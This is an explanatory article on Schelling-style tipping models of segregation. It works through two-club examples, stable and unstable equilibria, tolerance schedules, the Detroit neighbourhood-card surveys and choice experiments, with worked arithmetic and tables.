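# Tipping and unstable 50:50 mixes when people dislike being in the minority

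## Two groups, two options and the wish not to be outnumbered

A tipping model is a simplified description of how two groups sort themselves between places when each person cares about the mix of groups there. The place can be a neighbourhood, club, college, occupation or website, and the groups can be men and women, Black and white residents, or speakers of two languages. The American economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known tipping models between 1969 and 1978. Their main result is that the two groups can end up almost entirely apart even if everyone would happily share a place with the other group as long as they were not in the minority.

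Suppose that 100 people of group A and 100 people of group B each belong to one of two clubs, North and South. Both clubs have room for everybody, and anyone can switch freely. People care only about their *own-group share*, the fraction of people in their club who belong to their own group. Anyone with a share of at least one half is content, while anyone with a smaller share dislikes being in the minority and will switch if the other club would give them a higher share.

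### What counting rules out

Some of the outcome follows from arithmetic alone. If North has *a* members of group A and *b* members of group B, the As are the majority there when *a* is larger than *b*, and the Bs are the majority when *b* is larger than *a*. Both groups cannot be the majority in the same place, so if each insists on being the majority wherever it is, only complete separation satisfies everybody. Schelling (1971) remarks in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* that constraints like this one "contain no news unless one just never thought of them before".

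The same arithmetic covers milder demands. Two groups can both be satisfied in the same place only if the minimum shares they insist on add up to no more than one. If white residents want to be at least three quarters of a place and Black residents at least a third, no mix satisfies both. If the demands are two thirds and one fifth, a narrow band of mixes works, from two thirds to four fifths white. Even then, not everybody can live in such a mix if there are 100 people in each group. A place that holds all 100 white residents can take between 25 and 50 Black residents, and the rest have to live somewhere else.

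Because there are only two clubs, a lead for one group in North means an equal lead for the other group in South. If North has 60 As and 40 Bs, for example, South has 40 As and 60 Bs. There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 ways to divide the 200 people, and everybody is content in only 103 of them. In 101 of these, each club has as many As as Bs, including the two in which everybody is in one club. In the other two, the groups are fully apart.

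Those 103 states are the *equilibria* of this small system, meaning states in which nobody gains by switching option alone. A group that moved together could sometimes do better. The result also depends on the assumption that people don't value increases in their group's share beyond one half. An A who leaves one 50:50 club for another becomes one of 51 As among 101 members. If people valued every increase in their group's share, they would make that switch, and the even mix would not be an equilibrium.

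### From 50:50 to full separation

Start with 50 As and 50 Bs in each club. Everybody is content. Now one A leaves North for South for some unrelated reason, a friend perhaps, or a shorter walk. The 49 As still in North face 50 Bs, and the 50 Bs in South face 51 As. All 99 of these people are now in the minority, by one person, and each would be in the majority in the other club. Suppose that ten discontented people leave each club in every round (the pace is arbitrary):

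| | North (A:B) | As' share in North | South (A:B) | Bs' share in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50:50 | 50.0% | 50:50 | 50.0% |
| One A switches | 49:50 | 49.5% | 51:50 | 49.5% |
| Round 1 | 39:60 | 39.4% | 61:40 | 39.6% |
| Round 2 | 29:70 | 29.3% | 71:30 | 29.7% |
| Round 3 | 19:80 | 19.2% | 81:20 | 19.8% |
| Round 4 | 9:90 | 9.1% | 91:10 | 9.9% |
| Round 5 | 0:100 | – | 100:0 | – |

Each A who leaves North makes North worse for the As who stay, and makes South worse for the Bs there. Schelling made this argument in 1971. He allows that people may not mind the other group and may even prefer a mixed place. But if they all avoid being in the minority, only an exact 50:50 mix can sustain itself. Every other mix contains a minority, and once the minority leaves, the groups are completely separated.

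An equilibrium is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and *unstable* if the system moves away. The 50:50 state is unstable, since a single switch was enough to upset it. Full separation is stable, because an A who moves into a club of 100 Bs is one person in 101 and goes straight back. As Schelling puts it, somebody would have to move first, and nobody will. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points that lead to it. Every start with more As than Bs in North leads to an all-A North, and every start with more Bs leads to an all-B North. Each basin contains 5,050 starting points, and the 101 even splits lie on the border between them. Who moves first makes no difference in this case, because every switch by a discontented person widens the gap. In richer models, the order and speed of movement can decide the outcome.

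The rounds in the table show *tipping*, in which each departure or arrival prompts more and the mix moves from one equilibrium towards another.

### When people accept being a quarter

Schelling then supposes that people will accept being in the minority as long as their group makes up at least 25% of the place. This raises their *tolerance*, the highest ratio of other-group to own-group members at which a person will stay, from one to one to three to one. Any starting mix in which each group makes up between 25% and 75% now survives. In more extreme mixes, the minority leaves and only the other group remains.

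In the two clubs, a 60:40 North and a 40:60 South can stay as they are indefinitely. If North is 80:20 and South is 20:80, the 20 Bs in North leave for South, the 20 As in South leave for North, and the groups separate completely. When the clubs differ in size, one club losing its minority can cause the other to lose its minority too. Suppose North has 70 As and 10 Bs, and South has 30 As and 90 Bs. The As in South make up exactly 25% and are content, but the Bs in North make up only 12.5%, so they move to South. The As there are now 30 out of 130, or 23%, so they leave too. Schelling mentions this possibility, which depends on the numbers. If North instead has 30 As and 5 Bs, and South has the other 70 As and 95 Bs, the five Bs move to South, where the As still make up 41%. The moves then stop, leaving one all-A club and one mixed club.

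The surviving mixes are *neutral* equilibria rather than stable ones. If a 60:40 club becomes 61:39, nothing pushes it back to 60:40 or further away. Ordinary turnover can shift the mix unnoticed until the smaller group drops below a quarter, and then the club tips.

Chance can break up an even mix even when people want only a few others to agree with them. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, simulated 100 users with one of two opinions, spread over 20 online communities. At each step, one user met ten randomly drawn members of their community and moved to another community if too few agreed with them. A threshold of only 12% produced nearly complete sorting. In an evenly mixed community, a sample of ten contains at most one like-minded person about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), and over 100,000 steps that was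 enough to start a cascade of moves. The communities averaged five users, so lopsided ones arose easily by chance. Larger ones would probably sort more slowly.

The two versions of the club case also show that *tipping point* is ambiguous. When everybody avoids minority status, the tipping point is the 50:50 mix, an unstable equilibrium that divides two basins. The term is also commonly used for the last mix at which a stable mixed equilibrium still exists. The 25% line is roughly a tipping point in this second sense, except that the mixes on its safe side are neutral. Forecasters who name a tipping point should specify which sense they mean.

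### Parity and proportion

When the two groups differ in size, "evenly mixed" can mean two things. *Parity* means that the two groups are equally numerous within an option. The *proportional outcome* means that every option has the same mix as the whole population. With 100 people in each group, both mean a 50:50 mix.

Suppose there are 150 As and 50 Bs. If each club gets 75 As and 25 Bs, the outcome is proportional and the Bs are a 25% minority in both. Parity in North means, for example, 50 As and 50 Bs there, which leaves South with 100 As and no Bs. If nobody accepts being in the minority, this arrangement (or the same with the clubs swapped) is the only one that satisfies everybody and mixes the two groups in a club. If everybody accepts being a 25% minority, the proportional outcome is also acceptable, but if one B left either club, the remaining Bs there would fall below their limit.

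So an even mix in one college or occupation can go with a very uneven mix elsewhere, and a proportional outcome can leave one group in the minority everywhere. A proportional outcome can also be unstable. Haw and Hogan (2019), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganised segregation in two neighbourhoods*, analysed a model in which everyone lives in one of two neighbourhoods, people differ in tolerance, and the two groups may differ in size. When tolerances were the same in both neighbourhoods, having half of each group in each neighbourhood was always an equilibrium but never a stable one. Other mixes could be stable when the minority was small and very tolerant.

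### Where the idea came from

Property dealers talked about tipping before social scientists modelled it. In *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957), Morton Grodzins, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reported that they spoke among themselves of "tipping a building" or "tipping a neighborhood". He used "tip point" for the proportion of Black residents beyond which white residents begin to move out, and thought it varied between cities and between neighbourhoods. His strongest evidence came from Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan, who found no mixed neighbourhood in Chicago (25% to 75% non-white) where the change from white to Black occupancy had stopped between 1940 and 1950. Grodzins also described the zoning rules and violence that kept Black families out of the suburbs, so free choice was not the only cause of segregation.

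Schelling turned the idea into models. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a history of this work, traces them to a memorandum that Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1969. Schelling published a short article that year, the long paper in 1971 and a paper on neighbourhood tipping in 1972, and his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* brought an abridged version to a wide readership. James Sakoda, later a sociologist at Brown University, had already put two groups on a checkerboard and moved them according to their attitudes in his 1949 dissertation, which hardly anybody noticed. Hegselmann also points out that Schelling had to clear up an ambiguity in Grodzins, who used "tip point" sometimes for the mix at which one person leaves and sometimes for the mix at which a whole neighbourhood unravels. The first is that person's tolerance, and it can be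 far from the second.

It surprised people that two groups could end up living apart when everybody wanted only to avoid being outnumbered nearby. In the short article *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) lined up 35 people of each group in random order and let anybody move who had fewer than four of their own group among their eight nearest neighbours. By the time they had finished moving, the average person's own group outnumbered the other locally by more than five to one. *Schelling Redux* (Dokumacı and Sandholm, 2007) notes a similar gap between wishes and results in the United States, where surveys show that most people prefer neighbourhoods more diverse than the ones that exist.

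Differences between people widen the gap further. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, describes a model neighbourhood where the typical white resident is happy with 75% white neighbours, and others want somewhat more or less. The neighbourhood tips at 86% white, well above that level. Below 86%, the least tolerant leave, which pushes the next least tolerant over their limits, and so on until no white residents remain. Above it, the neighbourhood drifts to about 99% white. This can happen even if residents are not hostile on average. However, Easterly found that census data on American cities from 1970 to 2000 largely fail the tests that the model implies.

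### The questions in order

Average opinion, then, is a poor guide to the mix that results. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of tipping across several disciplines, makes whether and where a neighbourhood tips depend on how tolerance is distributed, on the starting ratio of the groups and on the rules by which people move. Anybody who has to predict or judge a mix needs to work through these questions, and the order matters because each answer feeds the next:

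1. What do people want? This means how content each person is at each own-group share, how much people differ, and how much they like one option for reasons that have nothing to do with who else is there.
2. Given those wishes, in which states does nobody gain by switching alone? The first club case had 103.
3. Which of those equilibria would survive one person's unplanned move? In the first case, two.
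4. Where does the system start, who moves first, and which equilibrium does it therefore reach?
5. Do real neighbourhoods, schools or jobs behave this way, or does something else explain the separation?
6. If a mixed state is worth having and will not last by itself, what would hold it in place?

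## Writing down and measuring the dislike of being a minority

Predicting a mix requires a rule that turns the make-up of a place into a preference for or against being there. The same person can choose different places under rules that sound alike. In the formulas below, *s* is the own-group share as a fraction, so a woman in a department of 12 women and 28 men has *s* = 0.3.

### Four rules

In Schelling's rule for a shared place, each person has their own limit on how many other-group members they will accept for each member of their own group. A person with a tolerance of *t* requires an own-group share of *s* ≥ 1/(1 + *t*), so a person with a tolerance of 0 accepts nobody from the other group. Easterly writes the limit directly as a minimum own-group share.

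People differ in their limits, so Schelling lists the tolerances of a whole group from highest to lowest in a tolerance schedule. In his first example, the schedule of 100 white residents is a straight line, on which the *n*th most tolerant person has a tolerance of 2 − *n*/50. The 25th accepts up to 1.5 Black residents for every white one, the 50th accepts one, the 75th accepts half, and the last accepts none. A place that is two thirds white has half a Black resident per white resident, so 75 of the 100 would live there. A place that is 40% white has 1.5 Black residents per white resident, so only 25 would live there.

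The personal limit treats all mixes on the same side of it alike. Somebody with a tolerance of 3 is as content at 26% as at 90%, and leaves as readily at 24% as at 2%. Dokumacı and Sandholm keep this feature when they turn the rule into a payoff. They set the payoff of living elsewhere to zero, and the payoff of staying can be any size as long as it is positive when the ratio is below the person's tolerance and negative when it is above.

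A second rule gives everybody a fixed penalty *c* for being outnumbered, so the payoff is −*c* if *s* is below one half and 0 otherwise. This suits cases where simply being in the minority matters, for instance because the majority wins every vote. The threshold is one half for everybody, and a member of a 49% minority gets the same penalty as a member of a 1% minority.

Under a third rule the payoff rises steadily with own-group share, as *b* × *s*, so small changes in the mix have small effects. But one half has no special meaning under this rule, which describes a liking for one's own group more than a dislike of being outnumbered. A gradual version of the dislike would subtract *b* × (½ − *s*) from the payoff when *s* is below one half and nothing otherwise.

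The fourth rule is for people who like an even mix best but would rather be in a large majority than in a small minority. The payoff rises until *s* = ½ and then falls more slowly. For example, it could be 20*s* up to *s* = ½ and 14 − 8*s* above that. The table compares the four rules, with *c* = 10 and *b* = 20.

| Own-group share | 10% | 25% | 49% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
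| Personal limit, tolerance 3 | leaves | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Fixed penalty | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 2 | 5 | 9.8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Peak at an even mix | 2 | 5 | 9.8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The last three rules give payoffs in points, so an analyst can weigh them against a *taste difference*, which is how much a person prefers one option for reasons unrelated to who else is there. Suppose a woman values North's swimming pool at six points, and her group makes up 40% of North and 60% of South. Under the fixed penalty, North is worth −10 + 6 = −4 to her and South is worth 0, so she chooses South. She chooses North under the steady rise, by 14 to 12, and under the peaked rule, by 14 to 9.2. If her group's share falls to 10% in North and rises to 90% in South, she also chooses South under the steady rise, by 18 to 8, but she still chooses North under the peaked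 rule, by 8 to 6.8.

By the same arithmetic, a resident's tolerance depends on how her neighbourhood's location compares with her alternatives, as well as on how she feels about the mix. Suppose that two white residents both follow the steady rise, and that each could move to an all-white area worth 20 points. The first likes the location of her present, mixed neighbourhood 10 points better. She stays if 20*s* + 10 ≥ 20, that is, down to a share of 50%, so her tolerance is 1. The second likes it 15 points better and stays down to 25%, so her tolerance is 3, although she feels the same about the mix. Schelling notes that tolerance is "specific to this location" and that people who seem intolerant in one place may have better alternatives. A schedule measured in one neighbourhood therefore doesn't carry over to another.

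### Shares or head counts

All four rules depend only on shares, so three women in a group of six are in the same position as 300 in a group of 600. Schelling assumes this for a shared place, with no advantage in having many of one's own group around. The number may matter more for a choir that needs enough speakers of a minority language, or for a website where people look for friends.

*Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2023) models a choice between two online platforms in which payoffs depend on the number of people from each group. All users agree on which platform is better. A user gains γ for each other member of their own group on the better platform, or 1 − γ on the worse one, and loses δ for each member of the other group on either. In one example there are 17 As and 13 Bs, with γ = 0.84 for the As and δ = 0.45.

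Suppose that one A and three Bs use the better platform, while 16 As and 10 Bs use the other. The A gets −3 × 0.45 = −1.35 and would get 16 × 0.16 − 10 × 0.45 = −1.94 by moving, so it stays, although As are only 25% of the better platform. Now suppose that eight more As and the remaining ten Bs join the better platform. As are now 41% of its users, and each A gets 8 × 0.84 − 13 × 0.45 = 0.87. The other platform now has eight As and no Bs, so an A would get 8 × 0.16 = 1.28 by moving there. The As therefore leave, even though their share has risen. Someone who compared only shares would leave in both situations. Lynham and Neary know of no empirical test of this prediction.

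Wanting company from one's own group can also separate people who have nothing against the other group. In one of Schelling's checkerboard experiments, everybody wanted three neighbours of their own group among the eight surrounding squares and did not care who their other neighbours were. On average, about 75% of a person's neighbours ended up being from their own group, which was about as much separation as when people demanded that at least half of their neighbours be like themselves.

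In small groups, it also matters whether people count themselves when they measure their own group's share. In a team of two women and two men, each woman's own-group share is 50% if she counts herself, but only one of her three teammates is a woman. In Schelling's model, people who want half of their eight neighbours to be like themselves want a share of five out of nine if they count themselves.

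### One schedule, two motives

Schelling developed his tolerance schedules for people who would rather live apart and tolerate the other group only up to a limit. He found that the same model also works, unchanged, for people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods. For them, the limit can be the point at which their dislike of being a very small minority outweighs their wish for a mixed neighbourhood.

Under the rules above, two people with different preferences can have the same tolerance. One follows the steady rise, so she would most like an all-own-group area, but she likes the mixed place 15 points better for its location. She stays as long as her group's share is at least 25%. The other follows the peaked rule, so he would most like an even mix, and he likes the mixed place's location only one point better. An all-own-group area is worth 6 points to him, so he stays as long as 20*s* + 1 ≥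 6, which again means a share of at least 25%. Both have a tolerance of 3, so the model treats them identically and they leave at the same moment. Someone who sees only the departures can't tell which of them wanted to live apart.

Schelling admits that this equivalence is limited. His schedules contain no upper bound on own-group share, so nobody ever leaves because a place has become too uniform. Representing a person who would leave for that reason requires a second limit. The two motives also lead to different choices when people can pick between an evenly mixed place and an all-own-group place of equal quality. The woman chooses the all-own-group place, and the man chooses the evenly mixed one.

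Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, extend the point to the many explanations that people have offered for such preferences, including attachment to a shared culture, the expectation of a hostile reception and worries about house prices. Explanations that lead to the same preference over mixes lead to the same moves and the same segregation. The explanation can therefore be ignored when predicting the mix under fixed conditions, but not when somebody wants to change the conditions, because a guarantee on house prices would change the preferences of people who fear a loss on their home but not those of people who dislike their neighbours.

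### The Detroit cards

American surveys used to ask white respondents whether they would mind if a Black person with similar income and education moved onto their block. The share who said they wouldn't mind rose from 35% in 1942 to 84% in 1972, while residential segregation in Detroit hardly fell. Farley, Schuman and colleagues (1978), in *Chocolate City, Vanilla Suburbs*, suspected that a question about one neighbour gave too little information. In 1976 they interviewed 734 white and 400 Black heads of household, or their spouses, in the Detroit area, and showed them cards with 15 houses, the respondent's in the middle. Each interviewer was the same race as the respondent.

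White respondents imagined living in an all-white neighbourhood and then looked at cards showing one, three, five and eight Black households. Those who said they would be uncomfortable also said whether they would try to move out. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage of white residents who would leave under Schelling's straight-line schedule.

| Black : white homes | White share | Uncomfortable | Would try to leave | Would leave on the straight line |
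|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:14 | 93% | 24% | 7% | 4% |
| 3:12 | 80% | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| 5:10 | 67% | 57% | 41% | 25% |
| 8:7 | 47% | 72% | 64% | 57% |

White Detroiters were thus less tolerant than Schelling's hypothetical residents at every mix. If we interpolate between the cards, half of them would have tried to leave by the time the white share fell to between 55% and 60%. The typical white respondent wanted a modest white majority, not just to avoid being outnumbered.

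The respondents were much stricter about moving in than about staying. More than a quarter would not consider a nice, affordable house in the neighbourhood with one Black family, half would not if there were three, and 84% would not if there were eight. Schelling's basic model uses one limit for both decisions, though he remarks that a family needs a stronger push to leave than to stay away. In Detroit, half of the white respondents would stay until the white share fell below 60%, but half refused to enter at 80%. A neighbourhood can therefore lose its white residents through ordinary turnover, without anybody fleeing. Farley and colleagues used the term "tipping point" for a white share of about 70%, where the percentage of white respondents who would move out equals the percentage who would move in. This definition leaves out how many Black families want to move in, so the point is neither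 an unstable equilibrium nor the last stable mix.

Black respondents ranked five cards, from all-Black to all-white apart from their own house. The card with seven other Black and seven white households was the favourite, with 62% putting it first and another 20% second. Almost all would have moved into any of the three mixed neighbourhoods, including one where theirs would be one of only three Black households. But 31% refused the all-Black neighbourhood, and more than half refused to be the only Black family. This is roughly the peaked rule, with a steep drop somewhere between a Black share of 20% and one of 7%. In Schelling's terms, most of these respondents had tolerances of at least 4, compared with less than 1 for the median white respondent, so a model that gives both groups the same rule would misdescribe 1976 Detroit.

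If every Black resident of a city that is 15% Black lived in a neighbourhood with the favoured 50:50 mix, 82% of white residents would have no Black neighbours. Clark and Fossett call this the paradox of weak minority preferences.

People's reasons help to show what "disliking being a minority" means. Of the Black respondents who refused to be the first family in a white area, about 90% said the white residents would not welcome them, and about one in six feared violence. Among the more than 400 white respondents who would leave at least one of the neighbourhoods, about 40% expected property values to fall. Others mentioned crime or feeling out of place. Farley, Steeh and colleagues (1994), in *Stereotypes and Segregation*, concluded from the Detroit surveys of 1976 and 1992 that stereotypes among white residents help to explain their resistance. In a later survey of several cities, analysed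 by Krysan (2002) in *Whites who say they'd flee*, 38% of white respondents said they would leave at least one of the mixed neighbourhoods. Those who lived in Detroit or endorsed negative stereotypes were especially likely to say so.

The share of white respondents in Farley's surveys who would try to leave a neighbourhood that became one-third Black fell from 40% in 1976 to 19% in the latest round, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *University Study Indicates a Lessening of Residential Racial Segregation* (2011). But the Institute for Social Research's note on *Farley's study of Detroiters' views on neighborhood racial composition* reports that in each survey between 1976 and 2004, a majority of white Detroiters found a 50% Black share much too high for comfort, while most Black Detroiters regarded a 50:50 mix as what "integrated" means.

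### Which rule fits the answers

The percentage of white Detroiters who said they would leave rose at a nearly constant rate as the white share fell. It rose by about 13 points for every 10-point fall between the first and second cards and again between the second and third, and by about 12 between the last two, which lie on either side of one half. Under the fixed penalty, few would have left until white households became a minority, and then many would have left at once. Being outnumbered had no visible separate effect, though with so few cards a small jump could go unnoticed.

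The answers also show that discomfort comes in degrees and begins well before people act on it. This counts against a pure personal limit, under which people are content until they leave. In a neighborhood that was 80% white, 42% would be uncomfortable but only 24% would try to leave, so 18% expected to stay despite their discomfort.

Clark (1991), in *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation*, compared survey answers with Schelling's theoretical schedules and argued that the two look similar. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, object that Clark assumed each person has a threshold. They used answers to neighbourhood cards from the Detroit survey and the Multi-City Study of Urban Inequality, and concluded that people respond continuously to the mix. Most respondents were unwilling to be in the minority, but they also distinguished between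 different minority positions. Researchers dispute how smooth preferences affect segregation in simulations, and Bruch and Mare returned to the question in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, a reply to critics.

A whole sample can produce a smooth curve even if each person in it has a sharp limit. If 100 people have limits at 100 different shares, the percentage who leave still rises smoothly as the mix changes, as in Schelling's straight line. Xie and Zhou (2012), in *Modeling individual-level heterogeneity in racial residential segregation*, interpret the survey data this way, as evidence that white residents differ widely in tolerance. To distinguish sharp limits that vary between people from graded preferences within each person, a researcher needs several graded answers from the same person. In the Detroit data, the best sign that individual preferences are graded too is the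 gap between discomfort and leaving.

The safest assumption for a model combines the two, so that satisfaction falls gradually as own-group share falls, with the rate and the starting point differing between people and between groups. How much these differences affect the result is less certain. Xie and Zhou found that varied tolerances lead to less segregation than uniform ones, but Clark and Fossett got similar results from simulations with varied and with uniform targets for own-group share.

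Asking people when they would leave can reveal a limit but not a favourite mix, and in Detroit only Black respondents ranked the cards. Later surveys asked people to draw their ideal neighbourhood. Clark and Fossett report that when respondents in Los Angeles filled a grid of houses around their own, 60% of Black, 66% of Latino, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents placed their own group in at least three of the eight adjacent houses. *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences?*, by Havekes, Bader and Krysan, reports that in such studies every group drew quite mixed neighbourhoods but wanted more of its own members than of any other single group. This preference was strongest among white respondents. White preferences may therefore also have a peak, at a higher own-group share than Black preferences.

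### Choice experiments

Cards vary only the mix, so respondents have to guess at everything else. A choice experiment describes several neighbourhoods by a list of features, varies the features between questions, and estimates from the choices how much each feature counts. The usual model gives each option a score *V*, the weighted sum of its features, and sets the probability of choosing option *i* to exp(*V*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*V*) over all options. For own-group share, this is the steady rise with chance added. Suppose that own-group share has a weight of 4 and two neighbourhoods differ only in that share. About 69% of people choose the first if the shares are 60% and 40%, and 52% do if they are 51% and 49%.

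Liebe, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2023), in *Maximizing Utility or Avoiding Losses?*, describe an experiment of this kind in Lugano, Switzerland. Participants repeatedly chose among three hypothetical neighbourhoods that differed in, among other things, the concentration of people of their own nationality and the share of foreigners. The statistical analysis sorted participants into three classes. Two classes liked having compatriots nearby and the third didn't much care, while the share of foreigners affected choices in only one class. Liking one's own group was more widespread than avoiding others. Surveys about only two groups cannot separate these motives, because a higher share of one group is automatically a lower share of the other.

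Liebe and colleagues ran their own experiment in four European cities, in which neighbourhoods varied in foreigner share and other features such as environmental quality. They compared the usual model with one in which people try to avoid regret. In that model, choosing neighbourhood *i* when *j* was available brings a regret of ln(1 + exp[β(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)]) for each feature *x*. With own-group share as the feature and β = 4, regret is 1.17 for choosing a 40% neighbourhood over a 60% one, 0.37 for the opposite choice, and 0.69 when the two are equal. Being 20 points behind therefore raises regret by more than being 20 points ahead lowers it. They found that people differ considerably in which rule they follow and that regret avoidance is common.

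This rule compares each neighbourhood with the others on offer, not with one half. With only two options, it makes the same prediction as the usual model. The two regrets differ by 1.17 − 0.37 = 0.80, which is exactly the difference in score under the usual model (4 × 0.2), and this equality holds for any two shares. An analyst studying only two clubs can therefore use the usual model, which is simpler. The choice of rule matters with three or more options, when regret favours those that are not far behind on any feature.

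### How far to trust stated choices

Nobody in these studies had to move, and there are several reasons to doubt people's answers. The simplest is that people may give the answer they think is respectable. Easterly cites Gallup polls in which the share of white Americans who said they would move if Black people came into their neighbourhood "in great numbers" fell from 73% in 1966 to 25% in 1997. The researchers who reported this change thought it didn't match the exodus of white families that often took place.

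People also react to the mix they think an area has, even if they are wrong. Farley and colleagues asked people about northwest Detroit, which was more than 99% white in 1970 and, judging by their sample, still more than 80% white in 1976. Of the white respondents, 85% thought it was at least half Black. A model that used the true shares would have mispredicted their behaviour.

Respondents' answers may also reflect other things they associate with race. Farley and colleagues offered a choice between two identical houses, one in northwest Detroit and one in a desirable suburb for $8,000 more, at a time when a typical house in northwest Detroit cost about $25,400. Among white respondents 90% chose the suburb, while 75% of Black respondents chose the city. If the $8,000 were purely the price of avoiding Black neighbours, it would be nearly a third of the value of the house. But "a desirable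 suburb" also suggests schools, taxes and safety, so the choice reflects all of these together. Choice experiments reduce this problem by stating the other features separately.

Actual moves are stronger evidence, but they are also ambiguous. Liebe and colleagues describe a study of households in Los Angeles County, which found that moves fit a model where people narrow the list of neighbourhoods before choosing better than one where they weigh every neighbourhood. Black, Latino and low-income households were more likely to consider areas where their own group was over-represented. Someone who never looked at a mixed neighbourhood may have disliked the mix or not known about the neighbourhood, and the move would look the same in either case. Bruch and Mare worked with both kinds of data and report that attitudes and behaviour lead to similar conclusions about preferences.

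Stated choices reflect the shape of preferences and the differences between groups reasonably well, but they are a weak guide to the exact share at which people will actually leave. An analyst who needs that share should try a range of values.

All of these measurements concern race or nationality in housing, and they are weak evidence about how women and men choose courses, teams or jobs. Changing courses is easier than moving house, and no property values are at stake. A comparable experiment would vary the gender mix separately from pay, hours and subject, because real occupations differ in all of them at once. It would also need to cover mixes on both sides of 50%, including very small minorities, because the four rules differ most there.

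## Finding the equilibria of one shared place

A tolerance schedule gives the number of people who would accept each mix, but not the mix that results, because everyone who arrives or leaves changes the ratio that the others respond to. Schelling worked out the effect of these moves in his *bounded-neighbourhood model*, in which the place has one boundary that everyone recognises, so each person is either inside or outside.

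Everyone in the model prefers this place to any other as long as its mix is within their tolerance. If it isn't, they leave for an area where their own group lives by itself, and they come back if the mix improves. They all know the current mix, and none of them tries to predict how it will change. The outside areas matter because Haw and Hogan found that a mix in a single neighbourhood may not last once both groups can also move to a second one.

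Schelling also assumes that the most tolerant members of each group enter first and leave last, so if 30 members of a group are inside, they are the 30 most tolerant. In reality, a very tolerant person may leave for a new job. Dokumacı and Sandholm dropped this assumption and tracked people at each level of tolerance separately. They found that changes in the totals inside still depend only on the current totals, and that the equilibria are practically the same. An analyst can therefore track only the number of people inside from each group.

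### From a schedule to a curve

Call the two groups As and Bs again, and let *t*(*x*) be the tolerance of the *x*th most tolerant A. Then

*T*(*x*) = *x* · *t*(*x*)

is the largest number of Bs that the *x* most tolerant As will all accept. For Schelling's straight-line schedule of 100 people, where *t*(*x*) = 2 − *x*/50, this gives *T*(*x*) = 2*x* − *x*²/50.

| As inside | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
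|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of the least tolerant of them | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bs they will all accept | 18 | 32 | 37.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 18 | 0 |

Schelling's text mistakenly has 36 Bs for 20 As. The curve rises at first because more As can tolerate more Bs at the same ratio. It falls later because each additional A is less tolerant than the one before. Schelling compares the step to how economists turn a demand curve into a revenue curve, by multiplying the number of buyers by the price the last of them will pay.

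If there are 50 Bs with the same spread of tolerances as the As, the *y* most tolerant Bs accept up to *T*(*y*) = 2*y* − *y*²/25 As. This curve peaks at 25 Bs, who accept up to 25 As. On a diagram with As along the bottom and Bs up the side, the As' curve is a hill, and the Bs' curve is a smaller hill lying on its side against the vertical axis.

In equilibrium, nobody in either group wants to enter or leave. If some As are inside and some outside, the least tolerant A inside must be exactly at their limit, so the number of Bs equals *T* for the As. If it were lower, another A would enter, and if it were higher, an A would leave. If all the As are inside, the number of Bs may also be lower than *T*, since no As are left to enter. If no As are inside, even the most tolerant A must prefer to stay out. The same conditions apply to the Bs. A mixed equilibrium with some of each group outside is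 therefore a point where the two curves cross.

Schelling notes that everybody inside can accept a mix only if the highest tolerances in the two groups multiply to more than one. For instance, if the most tolerant A accepts at most half a B per A, some B must accept more than two As per B. When both groups have tolerances up to 2, the product is 4, so some mixes are acceptable.

### 100 As and 50 Bs, with tolerances up to 2

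In two equilibria the place is segregated, with either all 100 As and no Bs or all 50 Bs and no As. A single B who joined the 100 As would face a ratio of 100 to 1, far above anyone's tolerance.

The mixed equilibrium must satisfy *b* = *a*(100 − *a*)/50 and *a* = *b*(50 − *b*)/25, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of As and Bs inside. The solution is about 21.7 As and 34.0 Bs. The numbers are not whole because the model treats each group as a continuous quantity. At this mix there are 1.57 Bs per A, which 21.7 of the As can accept, and 0.64 As per B, which 34.0 of the Bs can accept. The As make up 39% of the people inside, although they are two thirds of the population.

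Many other mixes would content everybody inside. Schelling's examples are 25 As with 25 Bs, and 16 As with 10 Bs. They are not equilibria, because people outside would also be content there and want to come in. The two curves divide the diagram into four regions, and people move differently in each:

| Region | Example (As, Bs) | Bs that the As accept | As that the Bs accept | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
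| Under both curves | 20, 20 | 32 | 24 | Both groups enter |
| Under the As' curve only | 60, 20 | 48 | 24 | As enter, Bs leave |
| Under the Bs' curve only | 10, 40 | 18 | 16 | Bs enter, As leave |
| Outside both curves | 80, 45 | 32 | 9 | Both groups leave |

If As are entering while Bs leave, each move makes the ratio better for the As and worse for the Bs, so the movement continues until the place is all A. The opposite movement leads to an all-B place. When both groups are entering or both are leaving, the outcome can depend on which group moves faster. Dokumacı and Sandholm proved that, in their version, one group's number only rises or only falls and the other's changes direction at most once, so the numbers never cycle.

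These movements suggest which equilibria will last. If three more As join the mix of 21.7 As and 34.0 Bs, there are roughly 25 As and 34 Bs. The 34 Bs accept only 22 As, so some Bs leave, while the As accept up to 37.5 Bs, so more As enter. The place becomes all A. If three As leave instead, the remaining 19 accept only 31 Bs, so more As leave, Bs enter and the place becomes all B. The mix therefore looks unstable. By contrast, if five Bs enter the all-A place, they accept only nine As and leave again. A few of the least tolerant As may move out in the meantime, but they come back.

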